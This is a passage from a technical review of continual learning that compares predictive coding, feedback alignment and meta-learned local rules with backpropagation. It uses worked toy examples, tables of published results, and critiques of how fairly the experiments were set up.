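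Lampinen's explanation is mostly scale and pretraining. In wider networks, the weight changes for different tasks are sparser and closer to orthogonal, so they interfere less. Pretrained networks forget less than networks trained from scratch, and the benefit grows with network size. Much of the remaining forgetting occurs in the output layer, while earlier layers keep the information. This fits what Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues found with replay.

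The argument is persuasive about large models but doesn't quite show that they have solved continual learning. Their developers still have the earlier data, can mix some of it into later stages, and can repeat a stage that went wrong. Lampinen accepts that interference has shrunk but not disappeared, and mentions aids such as intermediate stages that make the change in data more gradual and penalties for moving too far from the original model.

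On this view, the remaining problem is positive transfer. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may also come to understand the old ones better. Language models can often learn a new task from examples in a conversation, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge into later conversations. Written notes, document retrieval and training a model on its own conclusions all help. Lampinen leaves open whether combining them will be enough, or whether models need learning systems that work together across all timescales, without a sharp divide between what is learned in the current conversation and what is stored in the weights.

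Class means do badly by this standard because the average for one class depends only on that class's examples. Learning other classes later cannot damage or improve it, and the fifty-first class is no easier to learn than the first. Decorrelation allows a little transfer, because all the classes contribute to one covariance matrix, but more transfer requires hidden layers that keep learning.

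## Predictive coding and the claim of less interference

Predictive coding trains every layer of a network, so unlike methods with fixed features, it can compete with backpropagation at learning features. It also runs on ordinary architectures, so the two can be compared on identical networks. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, reported that predictive coding interferes less than backpropagation with what a network has already learned. Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, later derived when this should happen.

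### How a predictive coding network learns

In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next. If xₗ is the activity of layer l, its prediction error is

eₗ = xₗ − Wₗφ(xₗ₋₁),

and the network's energy is half the sum of the squared errors:

E = ½ Σₗ ‖eₗ‖².

To make a prediction, the network fixes its input layer to the data and lets all other activities change until the energy stops falling. Nothing constrains the output, so every error can reach zero. Each layer's activity then equals the value predicted for it, and the output is the same as in an ordinary forward pass.

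Training clamps both ends, the input to the data and the output to the target. The errors can no longer all vanish, so the hidden activities settle into a compromise:

Δxₗ = γ(−eₗ + φ′(xₗ) ⊙ Wₗ₊₁ᵀeₗ₊₁).

The first term pulls a layer towards the prediction it receives. The second pulls it towards activity that would predict the next layer better, and γ is a step size. Once the activities stop moving, the weights take one gradient step on the same energy:

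ΔWₗ = η eₗφ(xₗ₋₁)ᵀ.

The weight changes use only local signals, but settling still uses the transposed forward weights, so the weight transport problem remains. Song and colleagues start with equal forward and feedback weights, which stay equal because both receive the same changes. They add that weight decay could make unequal weights symmetric over time.

Song and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but doesn't hear the water, so it should change what it expects to hear and still expect the smell. The network for this example has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, with no activation function and all weights equal to 1. An input of 1 gives a hidden activity of 1 and outputs of (1, 1). Oliviers and colleagues use the target (−1, 1), so the first output has to fall by 2 and the second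 is already correct.

With both ends clamped, only the hidden activity h can move. The energy is

E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(−1 − h)² + ½(1 − h)².

It starts at 2 when h = 1 and reaches its minimum of 4/3 when h = 1/3. With γ = 0.1, each settling step covers 30% of the remaining distance, so ten steps bring h to within 0.02 of its final value. At the minimum, the errors are −2/3 at the hidden unit and −4/3 and 2/3 at the outputs. The table gives the resulting weight changes as multiples of the learning rate.

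| Weight | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| Input to hidden unit | −2 | −2/3 |
| Hidden unit to first output | −2 | −4/9 |
| Hidden unit to second output | 0 | 2/9 |

Both rules lower the weight into the hidden unit, which wrongly reduces the second output too. Backpropagation does not change the weight from the hidden unit to the second output, because that output had no error. In predictive coding, the fall in the hidden unit's activity, h, creates an error at the second output, and the network raises the weight to that output to compensate.

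### Prospective configuration and the case for a fair comparison

Song and colleagues call this principle prospective configuration. The activities first move towards the pattern the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change to consolidate that pattern. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activities follow. On this account, the initial movement of activities is useful, but earlier researchers had often treated it as an unwanted side effect and suppressed it to approximate backpropagation more closely.

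One argument that the comparison is fair is that both networks make the same prediction from the same weights. The loss is therefore the same function of the weights in both, and plain gradient descent on it would change a predictive coding network exactly as backpropagation does. Any difference in results should come from the learning rule. Song and colleagues also searched for the best learning rate separately for each rule and each test.

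This comparison is much more closely matched than the FlyModel's tests, since the layers, activation functions and input data are all the same. But predictive coding still needs a lot of extra computation to settle, and backpropagation with plain gradient steps may be a weak baseline for a rule whose updates already account for how the layers interact.

### The learning tests

The standard network in these tests had four layers with 32 units in each hidden layer. It trained on Fashion-MNIST in batches of 32 images for 64 epochs, and most tests used ten random seeds. Each test changed part of this setup.

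| Test | What changed | Error measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | Up to 15 layers, 64 units per hidden layer, 60 images per class, three seeds | Mean over training |
| Online learning | Smaller batches, down to one image per update | Mean over training, and minimum with one image per update |
| Small data | Fewer images per class | Minimum over training |
| Changing labels | Five of the ten labels reshuffled every 64 epochs, for 3,000 epochs | Mean over training |
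| Continual learning | Two tasks of five classes each, in alternation | Mean over training and both tasks |
| Larger images | Convolutional network on CIFAR-10, 80 epochs, three seeds | Minimum over training |

Predictive coding did better in every test and in three simple reinforcement learning problems. Song and colleagues present the results as curves and give almost no error values in the text, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly. They describe the gap as particularly large when labels changed. In the deep-network test, the gap widened with depth. The standard network reached a test error of about 12% under ordinary training.

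The learning rate was chosen to give the lowest value of the measure in the table. The mean is lower when a rule learns quickly, while the minimum is the value at the best epoch, however late that comes. Both are computed on the test set, so the figures are optimistic for both rules. This choice seems reasonable for most of the tests, because both rules had the same objective and fast learning was part of the claim.

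In continual learning, averaging the error over both tasks mixes forgetting with learning speed. Suppose one rule has 30% error on the task it has just practised and 50% on the other, while a second rule has 15% and 55%. The second rule has the lower mean, 35% against 40%, although the gap between its two tasks is twice as wide. Song and colleagues also plotted the two tasks separately and report that predictive coding both forgot less and relearned faster. But they chose the learning rates to optimise the combined score, and rates chosen to minimise forgetting at a given accuracy might have produced a different comparison.

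The continual learning test was also very short. The network alternated between two tasks, making four updates (128 images) on each before switching, and stopped after 84 updates (2,688 images). The setting was domain-incremental, with five outputs shared by both tasks. Each task kept returning, whereas the usual continual learning test never brings old data back. The test compared only the two learning rules, without added protection against forgetting, so it does not show how predictive coding compares with EWC or replay.

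The changing-labels test measures adaptation rather than memory, because the old labels become wrong. Only the meaning of the outputs changes, so the hidden features remain useful. A rule that mostly changed the output layer would therefore do well, and backpropagation with frozen hidden layers would have been a useful baseline.

Song and colleagues deliberately used small networks. They explain that the best fully connected networks for Fashion-MNIST are large enough to exceed 95% accuracy whichever rule trains them, so the rules can't be meaningfully compared. This is a good reason to use smaller networks in an experiment, but it also means that someone who only wants an accurate classifier could use a wider network instead of a new learning rule.

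### Target alignment in the toy network

Target alignment measures how directly an update moves the outputs towards the target. If r is the output error, here defined as the target minus the prediction, and Δŷ is the change in the prediction, the alignment is

r · Δŷ / (‖r‖ ‖Δŷ‖).

Alignment is 1 when the outputs move straight towards the target, 0 when they move at right angles to it, and negative when they move away. Song and colleagues treat low alignment as interference, because part of the update disturbs outputs that were already right.

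In the toy network, r is (−2, 0). To first order, the weight changes in the table above move the outputs by (−4, −2) under backpropagation and by (−10/9, −4/9) under predictive coding, again as multiples of the learning rate. The alignment is 0.89 for backpropagation and only slightly better, at 0.93, for predictive coding.

The size of this advantage depends on the target. Song and colleagues used (0, 1) in the same network, which halves the error and gives predictive coding an alignment of 0.99. Backpropagation's alignment stays at 0.89 because its update scales with the error. If the first output has to fall by an amount e, the hidden unit settles at 1 − e/3. Predictive coding is better aligned only when the error is not too large compared with the network's activity, which here means e below 2.25. At e = 3, the hidden activity is zero, the output weights receive no update, and alignment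 drops to 0.71. At e = 6, the hidden activity is negative and the first output moves in the wrong direction.

Oliviers and colleagues correct this by giving each layer its own learning rate, dividing the layer's update by the dot product of its input activity before and after settling. In the toy example with target (−1, 1), this product is 1 for the first layer and 1/3 for the second, so the output weights learn three times as fast. The outputs then move by (−2, 0), straight towards the target, and alignment is exactly 1. Oliviers and colleagues prove that this correction works for a single example in any deep linear network (one with several layers and no activation functions), provided none of the products is zero. The equivalent correction for backpropagation divides by the squared forward activity, which is 1 in both layers of the toy example, so it changes nothing there.

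### What the matrix S does

The general result for deep linear networks explains where the advantage comes from. Let Pₗ be the product of all the weight matrices above layer l, and let Mₗ = PₗPₗᵀ. For the top layer, Mₗ is the identity matrix. An update by backpropagation changes the prediction in proportion to

Σₗ ‖x̂ₗ₋₁‖² Mₗ r,

where x̂ is the activity in the forward pass. Each Mₗ can stretch the error in some directions and shrink it in others, so the sum usually points away from r. Predictive coding gives

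Σₗ (x*ₗ₋₁ · x̂ₗ₋₁) Mₗ S⁻¹ r, with S = Σₗ Mₗ,

where x* is the activity after settling. If the dot products are the same in every layer, the matrices add up to S, which cancels S⁻¹ and leaves a multiple of r. The network never has to calculate S⁻¹ explicitly, because the settled output error is already S⁻¹r. In the toy example, S has 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere, and S⁻¹r is (−4/3, 2/3), the pair of output errors found by settling.

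Predictive coding should therefore gain most in deep, narrow and pretrained networks. Depth adds more distorting matrices, narrow layers can lose some directions, and training can make the weights stretch some directions far more than others. Oliviers and colleagues tested the effect of uneven stretching by artificially increasing it in the weights. Alignment fell under both standard rules but stayed at 1 under predictive coding with layer-specific rates.

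The equal-activity condition mattered a great deal. The next table gives average target alignment over ten seeds for linear networks with 512 units in every layer, using two ways of setting the starting weights. One keeps activity at about the same size from layer to layer. The other, the default in the software library PyTorch, shrinks the squared activity about threefold at each layer.

| Hidden layers | Stable activity, backpropagation | Stable activity, predictive coding | Default, backpropagation | Default, predictive coding |
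|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

When the starting weights keep activity stable, predictive coding has a large advantage that grows with depth. With the default weights, most of that advantage is gone at eight hidden layers, and at twelve predictive coding is much worse on average than backpropagation. Its results at twelve layers also vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.52. Some of the dot products become negative, as in the toy example with a large error. A fair test of the theory therefore has to control the starting weights as well as the architecture.

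The loss function matters too, because the theory assumes squared error, whereas classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which compares predicted probabilities with the correct class. When Oliviers and colleagues used cross-entropy in linear networks on handwritten digits, standard predictive coding had an alignment of 0.95 and backpropagation 0.98. Calculating the output error once and holding it fixed during settling raised predictive coding to 1.00. In a narrower, deeper network, the fixed error gave 0.90, slightly below backpropagation's 0.92.

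### Tests on images

Oliviers and colleagues also trained nonlinear autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a small number of units (the bottleneck) and then reconstruct it. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which has larger photographs than the other two. For each configuration, they chose the learning rate with a search on one seed and then did three runs. The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error after 300 updates for the two CIFAR datasets and after 250 updates for STL-10.

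| Dataset and weight layers | Backpropagation, 256-unit bottleneck | Predictive coding, 256-unit bottleneck | Backpropagation, 16-unit bottleneck | Predictive coding, 16-unit bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.111 | 0.080 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 0.153 | 0.059 | 0.191 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 | 0.101 | 0.047 | 0.120 | 0.082 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 0.156 | 0.062 | 0.216 | 0.097 |
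| STL-10, 4 | 0.160 | 0.086 | 0.185 | 0.115 |
| STL-10, 8 | 0.234 | 0.097 | 0.237 | 0.126 |

Predictive coding had the lower error in all 18 configurations tested, including those with a 64-unit bottleneck. Backpropagation's error was 1.4 to 2.6 times as large. The differences were far bigger than the variation between seeds, and the ratio grew with depth, as predicted.

The results do not support the prediction that narrower networks increase the advantage in learning. In all six series, the ratio between the two errors shrank each time the bottleneck narrowed. On CIFAR-10 with four weight layers, for example, it fell from 2.0 to 1.8 to 1.4. The absolute difference between the errors followed no consistent pattern. A narrow bottleneck may hide an advantage, however, because it limits how well any rule can reconstruct an image.

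The tests also stopped very early. At a batch size of 64, which the same paper uses for its other autoencoder, 300 updates would cover less than two fifths of CIFAR-10's training images. The deep STL-10 networks trained by backpropagation had almost the same error at every bottleneck width, so they had probably barely begun to learn. The results show that predictive coding makes faster progress per update at the start, but not what error either rule would eventually reach.

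Alonso, Krichmar and Neftci (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Optimization in Predictive Coding Networks*, trained autoencoders for longer, up to 100 epochs, on CIFAR-10 and house-number photographs. Their predictive coding networks also reduced the loss much faster at first, even when backpropagation used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. But when each rule had a suitable optimiser, the two ended at similar losses.

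### Whether a better optimiser closes the gap

Natural gradient methods provide perfect target alignment. Ordinary gradient descent treats each weight separately, although changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. A natural gradient method corrects for this by multiplying the gradient from backpropagation by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which describes how the effects of different weights on the output overlap.

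In the toy network, the natural gradient changes the three weights by −2/3, −4/3 and 2/3, which is the smallest combination of changes that moves the outputs in this way. Predictive coding with layer-specific learning rates makes exactly the same changes. The improvement from 0.89 to 1 therefore does not require predictive coding, because an optimiser can convert the gradient from backpropagation into the natural gradient.

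The equivalence extends to linear networks trained on batches, where Oliviers and colleagues prove that a corrected version of predictive coding follows the natural gradient. Their numerical check agreed to machine precision. They did not train a backpropagation network with natural gradients for comparison. Their rescaled version of backpropagation corrects for the activity entering each layer but not for the weights above it, which S accounts for. As expected from a partial correction, it performed better than plain backpropagation but worse than rescaled predictive coding.

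Full natural gradients take a lot of computation because the Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every weight. Approximations exist, but they have drawbacks. Ordinary predictive coding interests neuroscientists because it gets part of the same benefit from local signals. The fully corrected version is less biologically plausible, and Oliviers and colleagues present it as an upper limit on performance rather than a model of the brain.

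Other researchers have reached similar explanations. Alonso and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, predictive coding approximates implicit gradient descent, which uses the gradient at the point where a step ends instead of where it starts. *Understanding Predictive Coding as an Adaptive Trust-Region Method* (Innocenti, Singh and Buckley, 2023) relates predictive coding to optimisers that limit each step according to the curvature of the problem. In both accounts, predictive coding uses information about curvature, which plain gradient descent ignores.

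The advantage is easiest to see when all the weights are small. In a chain of three weights, each 0.1, with an input of 1 and a target of 1, the output is only 0.001. Backpropagation's gradient for the last weight is about 0.01 in size, because it contains the product of the other two weights. In predictive coding, the gradient is about 0.11. A larger last weight lets the hidden activity absorb more of the error, which lowers the energy even when the output hardly improves. A predictive coding network can therefore leave this region, where the loss is nearly flat, much sooner.

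Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, thinks this probably explains why the 15-layer network that Song and colleagues tested learned quickly. It had only 64 units per hidden layer, and narrow networks start closer to the flat region. But Adam also escapes such regions faster than plain gradient descent, and the skip connections in ResNets largely avoid them. Based on the theory and not a direct test, Innocenti expects backpropagation to converge at least as fast as predictive coding in deep, wide ResNets with an adaptive optimiser.

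Adam does not remove the difference in every experiment. The early lead in Alonso and colleagues' autoencoders persisted with Adam, and Song and colleagues still found an advantage on CIFAR-10 when they used Adam for both rules. In the CIFAR-10 test, predictive coding updated its weights at each of 16 settling steps, so Song and colleagues, unusually, also made backpropagation update 16 times on each batch before moving to the next. This equalised the number of updates, but it may not be the best way to use backpropagation. A baseline with one update per batch and more epochs would have helped to check this.

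Widening the network may close the gap without changing the optimiser. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) proves that in linear residual networks, the predictive coding and backpropagation gradients converge as width grows relative to depth, provided the weights and learning rates are scaled so that training remains stable and the hidden features keep learning. The relative difference between the gradients is roughly proportional to depth divided by width. In the paper's experiments, the gradients also aligned closely in wide convolutional networks and transformers. These findings don't contradict the results from the 512-unit networks of Oliviers and colleagues, because those networks scale their weights differently. But if both rules give a wide network nearly the same gradients, it should also forget nearly the same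 amount under either rule.

### The cost of settling

In tests by Song and colleagues, predictive coding took up to 128 settling steps for each weight update, and usually stopped at about 60. Oliviers and colleagues used 100 steps for their image autoencoders. For a network with L weight matrices, Alonso and colleagues count about 2L − 1 matrix multiplications per settling step. A backpropagation update needs about 3L − 1, including the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight changes. Sixty settling steps therefore require roughly as many matrix multiplications as 40 backpropagation updates.

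For the eight-layer autoencoders, one predictive coding update takes about as much computation as 65 backpropagation updates, so backpropagation could have made nearly 20,000 updates with the computation used for 300 predictive coding updates. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of updates is still relevant, since an animal may meet an event only once and have time to process it. But a fair test of learning from few examples would also let backpropagation reuse each example any number of times.

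Settling can take much less computation than it does in the ordinary procedure. Alonso and colleagues update the layers one after another from the output down, so an error reaches every layer in a single pass, and they needed only three steps for image classification. Innocenti judges that the ordinary procedure still takes orders of magnitude more computation than backpropagation on standard hardware. Song and colleagues suggest analog hardware, in which the activities could settle physically instead of through repeated calculation. They disclose that three of them are shareholders in Fractile, which designs AI hardware.

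In the toy network, Oliviers and colleagues found that stopping after fewer steps could increase alignment, because the error had barely reached the hidden unit and most of the learning took place in the output weights. High alignment can therefore be a sign that the hidden layers are hardly learning.

### Alignment and forgetting are different things

Target alignment concerns only the output for the example the network is learning now, while forgetting concerns the outputs for other examples, so an update can have perfect alignment and still cause forgetting. For example, a network with two inputs, one output, no hidden layers and two weights of 0.5 correctly gives 1 for the input (1, 1). It then learns that the input (1, 0) should give 0. The update lowers the first weight to zero, which moves the output straight to its target, so alignment is 1. But the output for (1, 1) falls to 0.5.

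Song and colleagues point out that networks without hidden layers always have perfect alignment on a single example. Such networks can still forget badly, as happened when Janson and colleagues trained an output layer on frozen features.

Song and colleagues say that prospective configuration reduces interference between weight changes while a network learns a single association, and that the brain probably has separate mechanisms to protect earlier associations. Oliviers and colleagues add that standard predictive coding has no mechanism for removing interference between examples, and alignment falls under both rules as batches grow. Their correction needs all the examples in the same batch, and the batch cannot contain more examples than the narrowest layer has neurons. A continual learner no longer has the old examples, so it cannot apply the correction to them.

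Alonso and colleagues found that predictive coding makes far smaller updates in early layers than in later ones. If the same happened in the alternating-task test, it may be another explanation for the reduced forgetting, because early layers that changed very little could have kept the features for both tasks. An easy way to check would be to train a network using backpropagation with lower learning rates in its early layers.

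The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Bogacz co-wrote both main papers and the work on wide networks. Innocenti's 2025 University of Sussex thesis is more independent, and notes that predictive coding's reported advantages "have not been consistently observed". Alonso and colleagues, who also worked elsewhere, found that plain predictive coding often learned quickly but then settled for a worse result. On CIFAR-10 with fully connected networks, it reached 54.2% accuracy, compared with 56.6% for backpropagation. A purpose-built optimiser raised predictive coding to 57.7%. Neither the thesis nor this study repeats the continual learning test. *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2025) reports less forgetting when replay uses predictive coding, but predictive coding is only one part of the system it tests.

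## Replacing the learning rule inside continual learning systems

The tests of predictive coding used networks with no added protection against forgetting. A practical continual learner normally includes some, such as replay or EWC, so it matters whether a new learning rule still helps alongside these methods. Several studies have put biologically plausible rules inside larger systems, some changing only the feedback weights and others replacing almost every part of the network.

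### Changing only the feedback weights

*Does Alignment help continual learning?* (Daram and Kudithipudi, 2024) kept the usual networks and protection methods and changed only how errors travel back. Each layer has forward weights W and separate backward weights B. Errors pass back through B to update W, as in feedback alignment, but each training step also updates B to reduce one of three penalties. In the table, a is a layer's activity, a′ is the next layer's activity, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, and the Greek letters are constants.

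| Rule | Penalty | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| Information alignment | −β₁aᵀBa′ + ½β₂‖B‖² + ½β₃‖Ba′‖² | β₁aa′ᵀ − β₂B − β₃Ba′a′ᵀ |
| Symmetric alignment | ½α₁‖B‖² − α₂tr(BW) | α₂Wᵀ − α₁B |
| Activation alignment | −γ₁aᵀBa′ + ½γ₂‖aᵀB‖² | γ₁aa′ᵀ − γ₂aaᵀB |

Only information alignment is local. Symmetric alignment uses the forward weights directly, so it still relies on weight transport, but spreads it over many steps. For example, if both of its constants are 0.1, a backward weight is 1.5 and the matching forward weight is 2, the backward weight moves to 1.55 and then to 1.595, closing a tenth of the remaining gap at each step.

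Activation alignment also moves B towards Wᵀ. In a linear layer a′ = Wa, so with equal constants the change in B becomes γaaᵀ(Wᵀ − B), which is zero once B equals Wᵀ. Both rules therefore tend towards backpropagation, and it would be surprising if they forgot much less than it does.

Daram and Kudithipudi combined each rule with six methods that store no old images and four that do. The first group includes online EWC, synaptic intelligence and NEO, which protects whole neurons according to their activity. It also includes learning without forgetting, which trains the network to keep giving its earlier outputs. The second group includes plain replay and A-GEM, a more efficient version of GEM. They used a network with two hidden layers of 400 units for Split MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 (five tasks) and CIFAR-100 (ten tasks). The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

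| Protection and test | Backpropagation | Information alignment | Symmetric alignment | Activation alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 61.2 | 60.6 | 62.7 | 63.3 |
| Online EWC, Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 65.4 | 63.3 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Online EWC, CIFAR-10, task-incremental | 85.8 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| Synaptic intelligence, CIFAR-10, task-incremental | 85.6 | 83.5 | 88.1 | 87.4 |
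| Online EWC, CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 19.5 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 19.4 |
| NEO, CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 25.6 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Online EWC, CIFAR-100, class-incremental | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Plain replay, CIFAR-10, task-incremental | 91.2 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Plain replay, CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 44.8 | 41.3 | 43.5 | 42.1 |
| Plain replay, CIFAR-100, class-incremental | 37.6 | 32.1 | 38.5 | 37.2 |
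| A-GEM, CIFAR-100, class-incremental | 20.4 | 19.2 | 21.9 | 22.7 |

Daram and Kudithipudi concluded that alignment consistently improved the penalty methods but did not noticeably improve replay. Symmetric alignment was mostly the best rule for penalties on individual weights, activation alignment was best for NEO, and backpropagation was best for Learning without Forgetting.

### Did the penalty methods really gain?

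Most of the gain disappears when all the CIFAR results are averaged. The next table shows the average difference from backpropagation in percentage points, with all six methods that don't store images classed as penalties.

| Rule | With penalties (22 comparisons) | With replay (16 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Information alignment | −1.9 | −2.9 |
| Symmetric alignment | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Activation alignment | +0.1 | −0.4 |

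The apparent gain comes largely from picking the best of three alignment rules after seeing the results. If backpropagation and the three rules were equally good, one of the three would come first 75% of the time. At least one alignment rule beat backpropagation in 17 of the 22 penalty comparisons, where chance would give about 16 or 17. With replay, an alignment rule came first in 11 of 16 comparisons, where chance would give 12.

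A few differences are harder to dismiss. NEO gained 2.1 points from activation alignment on class-incremental CIFAR-10, far more than the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100, though, the same combination gained less than 0.1. Some comparisons could hardly have shown a difference, because a network that remembers only the last pair of CIFAR-10 classes scores up to 20%, and every version with online EWC scored between 19 and 20%. (In the Split MNIST results, one penalty method also has identical accuracies and standard deviations under backpropagation and activation alignment in both settings, which is probably a copying error.)

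Daram and Kudithipudi suggest that alignment helps penalties because their importance estimates are based on how weights move or how neurons fire, and aligning the weights or activities makes these signals clearer. They compared each layer's responses to the same images before and after the second task, and found that the responses generally changed less with alignment. This fits their explanation, but the responses would also change less if the network had learned less of the second task.

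If there is a small real gain, a simpler explanation is that lagging feedback gives the hidden layers less accurate error signals, so they may change less, much as they would under a stronger penalty. Replay already protects these layers by including old images in training, so weaker error signals would mostly slow learning. Retuning the penalty for backpropagation would test this.

Symmetric alignment also handled noise added during training better than backpropagation did. However, the noise was added to the changes in B under alignment, where the steady pull towards the forward weights averages much of it out, and directly to the gradients under backpropagation. The test therefore doesn't show that alignment tolerates the same noise better.

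### A local rule with a learned starting point

Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2020), in *Learning to Learn with Feedback and Local Plasticity*, replaced the whole weight update and found a much larger difference. Their network first computes its output as usual. Separate feedback weights Bᵢ then carry the target, or the output error, straight to each learning layer and shift its activity:

xᵢ ← (1 − βᵢ)xᵢ + βᵢ ReLU(Bᵢy − b).

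Here y is the target or error, b is a constant offset, and βᵢ sets how strongly feedback replaces the layer's own activity. Each weight then follows Oja's rule with its own learning rate α, using the receiving unit's activity after feedback. When βᵢ is zero, the layer learns without supervision.

Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar did not use random feedback weights but found them by meta-learning, in which an outer training process improves how a network learns. In each short simulated "lifetime", the network learned a series of examples with the local rule and was then tested. They backpropagated through the entire lifetime to adjust the starting weights, the feedback weights, each weight's α and, for the regression task, the βs, so as to improve the test result. They repeated this for 20,000 lifetimes on regression and 40,000 on images.

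The baseline had the same architecture and matching meta-training but used gradient descent within each lifetime. It came from OML, an earlier meta-learner for continual learning.

In the regression task, a nine-layer network learned ten sine functions from 400 batches of 32 points. For Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, it learned five new characters from five examples each, one example at a time. The table gives mean squared error for the sine functions and percentage error for Omniglot.

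| Method | Sine, shuffled | Sine, one function at a time | Omniglot, shuffled | Omniglot, one character at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the output layer learns | 0.050 | 0.035 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Local rule, two layers learn | 0.00093 | 0.0016 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Local rule, three layers learn | 0.00051 | 0.0068 | not tested | not tested |
| Gradient baseline (three layers for sine, two for Omniglot) | 0.00057 | 0.069 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
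| Original OML (same numbers of layers) | 0.072 | 0.40 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The local rule was about as accurate as gradient descent on shuffled data, so its better retention didn't come from learning less. When the sine functions arrived in sequence, its error was 43 times lower than gradient descent's, or 10 times lower when both networks had three learning layers. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar also found that learning each new function changed the network's answers for earlier ones far less with the local rule. The rule's weight updates often aligned only weakly with the gradient, and in some layers they pointed partly against it.

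The baseline still had some disadvantages. On the sequential sine task it did worse than a network that trained only its output layer, so training fewer layers might have helped it. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar also had to start its meta-training on the sine task from forward weights found for the local rule, because otherwise it had difficulty using its hidden layers. This made the baseline stronger, but those weights may not have been the best for gradient descent. Each regression result averages only two meta-trained networks. On sequential Omniglot, improving the original OML lowered the error by 3.6 points, and switching to the local rule lowered it by another 0.7.

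More importantly, backpropagation had trained both networks over thousands of lifetimes to perform well on the whole sequence. The experiment shows that a local rule can retain a great deal when it has suitable starting weights and feedback, but not that Oja's rule would do so from an ordinary random start. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar also prove that a large enough network of this kind can approximate any learning algorithm, which would include algorithms that forget everything, so locality alone can't explain the retention.

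Meta-learning may have produced starting weights that keep the tasks apart. In the regression task, the input includes a number identifying the current function, so the starting weights could route different functions through partly different units. The lifetimes were also short, with only 25 examples for Omniglot, and the test lifetimes were as long as those in meta-training.

This division of labour makes sense as a model of biology because evolution could serve as the outer process, and the objections to backpropagation in the brain wouldn't apply to evolution. However, Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar acknowledge that a genome could not specify starting connections as precisely as their method does.

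### Predictive coding as a generator for replay

Another option is to keep the classifier and change the model that generates images for replay. *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning*, a December 2025 preprint by Nalagatla and Grandhe, compares a four-layer predictive coding generator with a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained by backpropagation. A VAE compresses images into a few random variables and learns to generate images from them. Both systems used the same type of classifier, optimiser, batch size and number of epochs, with equal amounts of real and generated data. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

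| Dataset | Accuracy, predictive coding | Accuracy, VAE | Forgetting, predictive coding | Forgetting, VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 94.2 | 89.1 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 78.5 | 68.2 | 8.3 | 18.7 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 65.3 | 52.1 | 12.4 | 24.9 |

The abstract reports an average improvement in retention of 15.3%, which is probably the relative gain in accuracy. In the table, accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 points, a relative gain of about 15.4%. The results section describes the 15.3% as a reduction in forgetting, but the table shows that forgetting fell by an average of 8.9 points, or 57% in relative terms.

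The two systems seem to have learned new tasks about equally well. Adding each system's forgetting to its final accuracy gives about 87% for both on CIFAR-10 and 77 to 78% on CIFAR-100. If the figures are right, the predictive coding system retained more of what it learned.

But the experiment changed the generator's design and objective along with its learning rule. A VAE is trained both to reproduce its images and to match its latent variables to a fixed distribution, which often makes its samples blurry. Better samples would improve replay whichever rule had trained the generator. To isolate the rule's effect, Nalagatla and Grandhe would have needed to train the same predictive hierarchy by backpropagation. They also tried different depths and error weightings for the predictive coding network, while the VAE just used that network's depth.

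The preprint also does not state whether the network was given the task identity at test time. In Daram and Kudithipudi's tests with ResNet-18 and the same CIFAR-100 split, replaying stored images reached at most about 41% accuracy in the class-incremental setting, where the task identity is withheld, and 70% in the task-incremental setting, where it is provided. A result of 65.3% with generated images would therefore be remarkable in the class-incremental setting but ordinary in the task-incremental one.

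### Local learning without protection

*Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning*, a July 2026 review with a small benchmark, compares a standard form of predictive coding, which uses a local learning rule, with backpropagation, without any protection against forgetting. After 400 epochs on a two-task sequence, the predictive coding network had forgotten only 6.5%, but it had not finished learning the second task. When both networks were trained to convergence, each forgot 38%.

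The review explains this by noting that the local update becomes the backpropagation gradient when the output is nudged only very weakly toward the target. This can't fully explain the main experiments, which fixed the output at the target. There, the cosine similarity between the local update and the gradient was only about 0.62. Evidently, a network can forget badly even when its updates differ substantially from the gradient.

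The main benchmark then added replay to the local network, with a small generator trained for each class. The generator was either a predictive coding autoencoder or a set of principal components that Oja's rule could learn. The previous classifier labelled the generated images, which were then added to the next task's training data. The table gives class-incremental accuracy on Split MNIST.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
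|---|---|
| Local network, no protection | 19.3 |
| Backpropagation with EWC | 19.3 |
| Backpropagation with synaptic intelligence | 19.4 |
| Local network, replay of random noise | 23.2 |
| Local network, replay of generated images | 86.8 |
| Local network, replay of stored images | 90.2 |
| Local network, all classes together | 90.3 |

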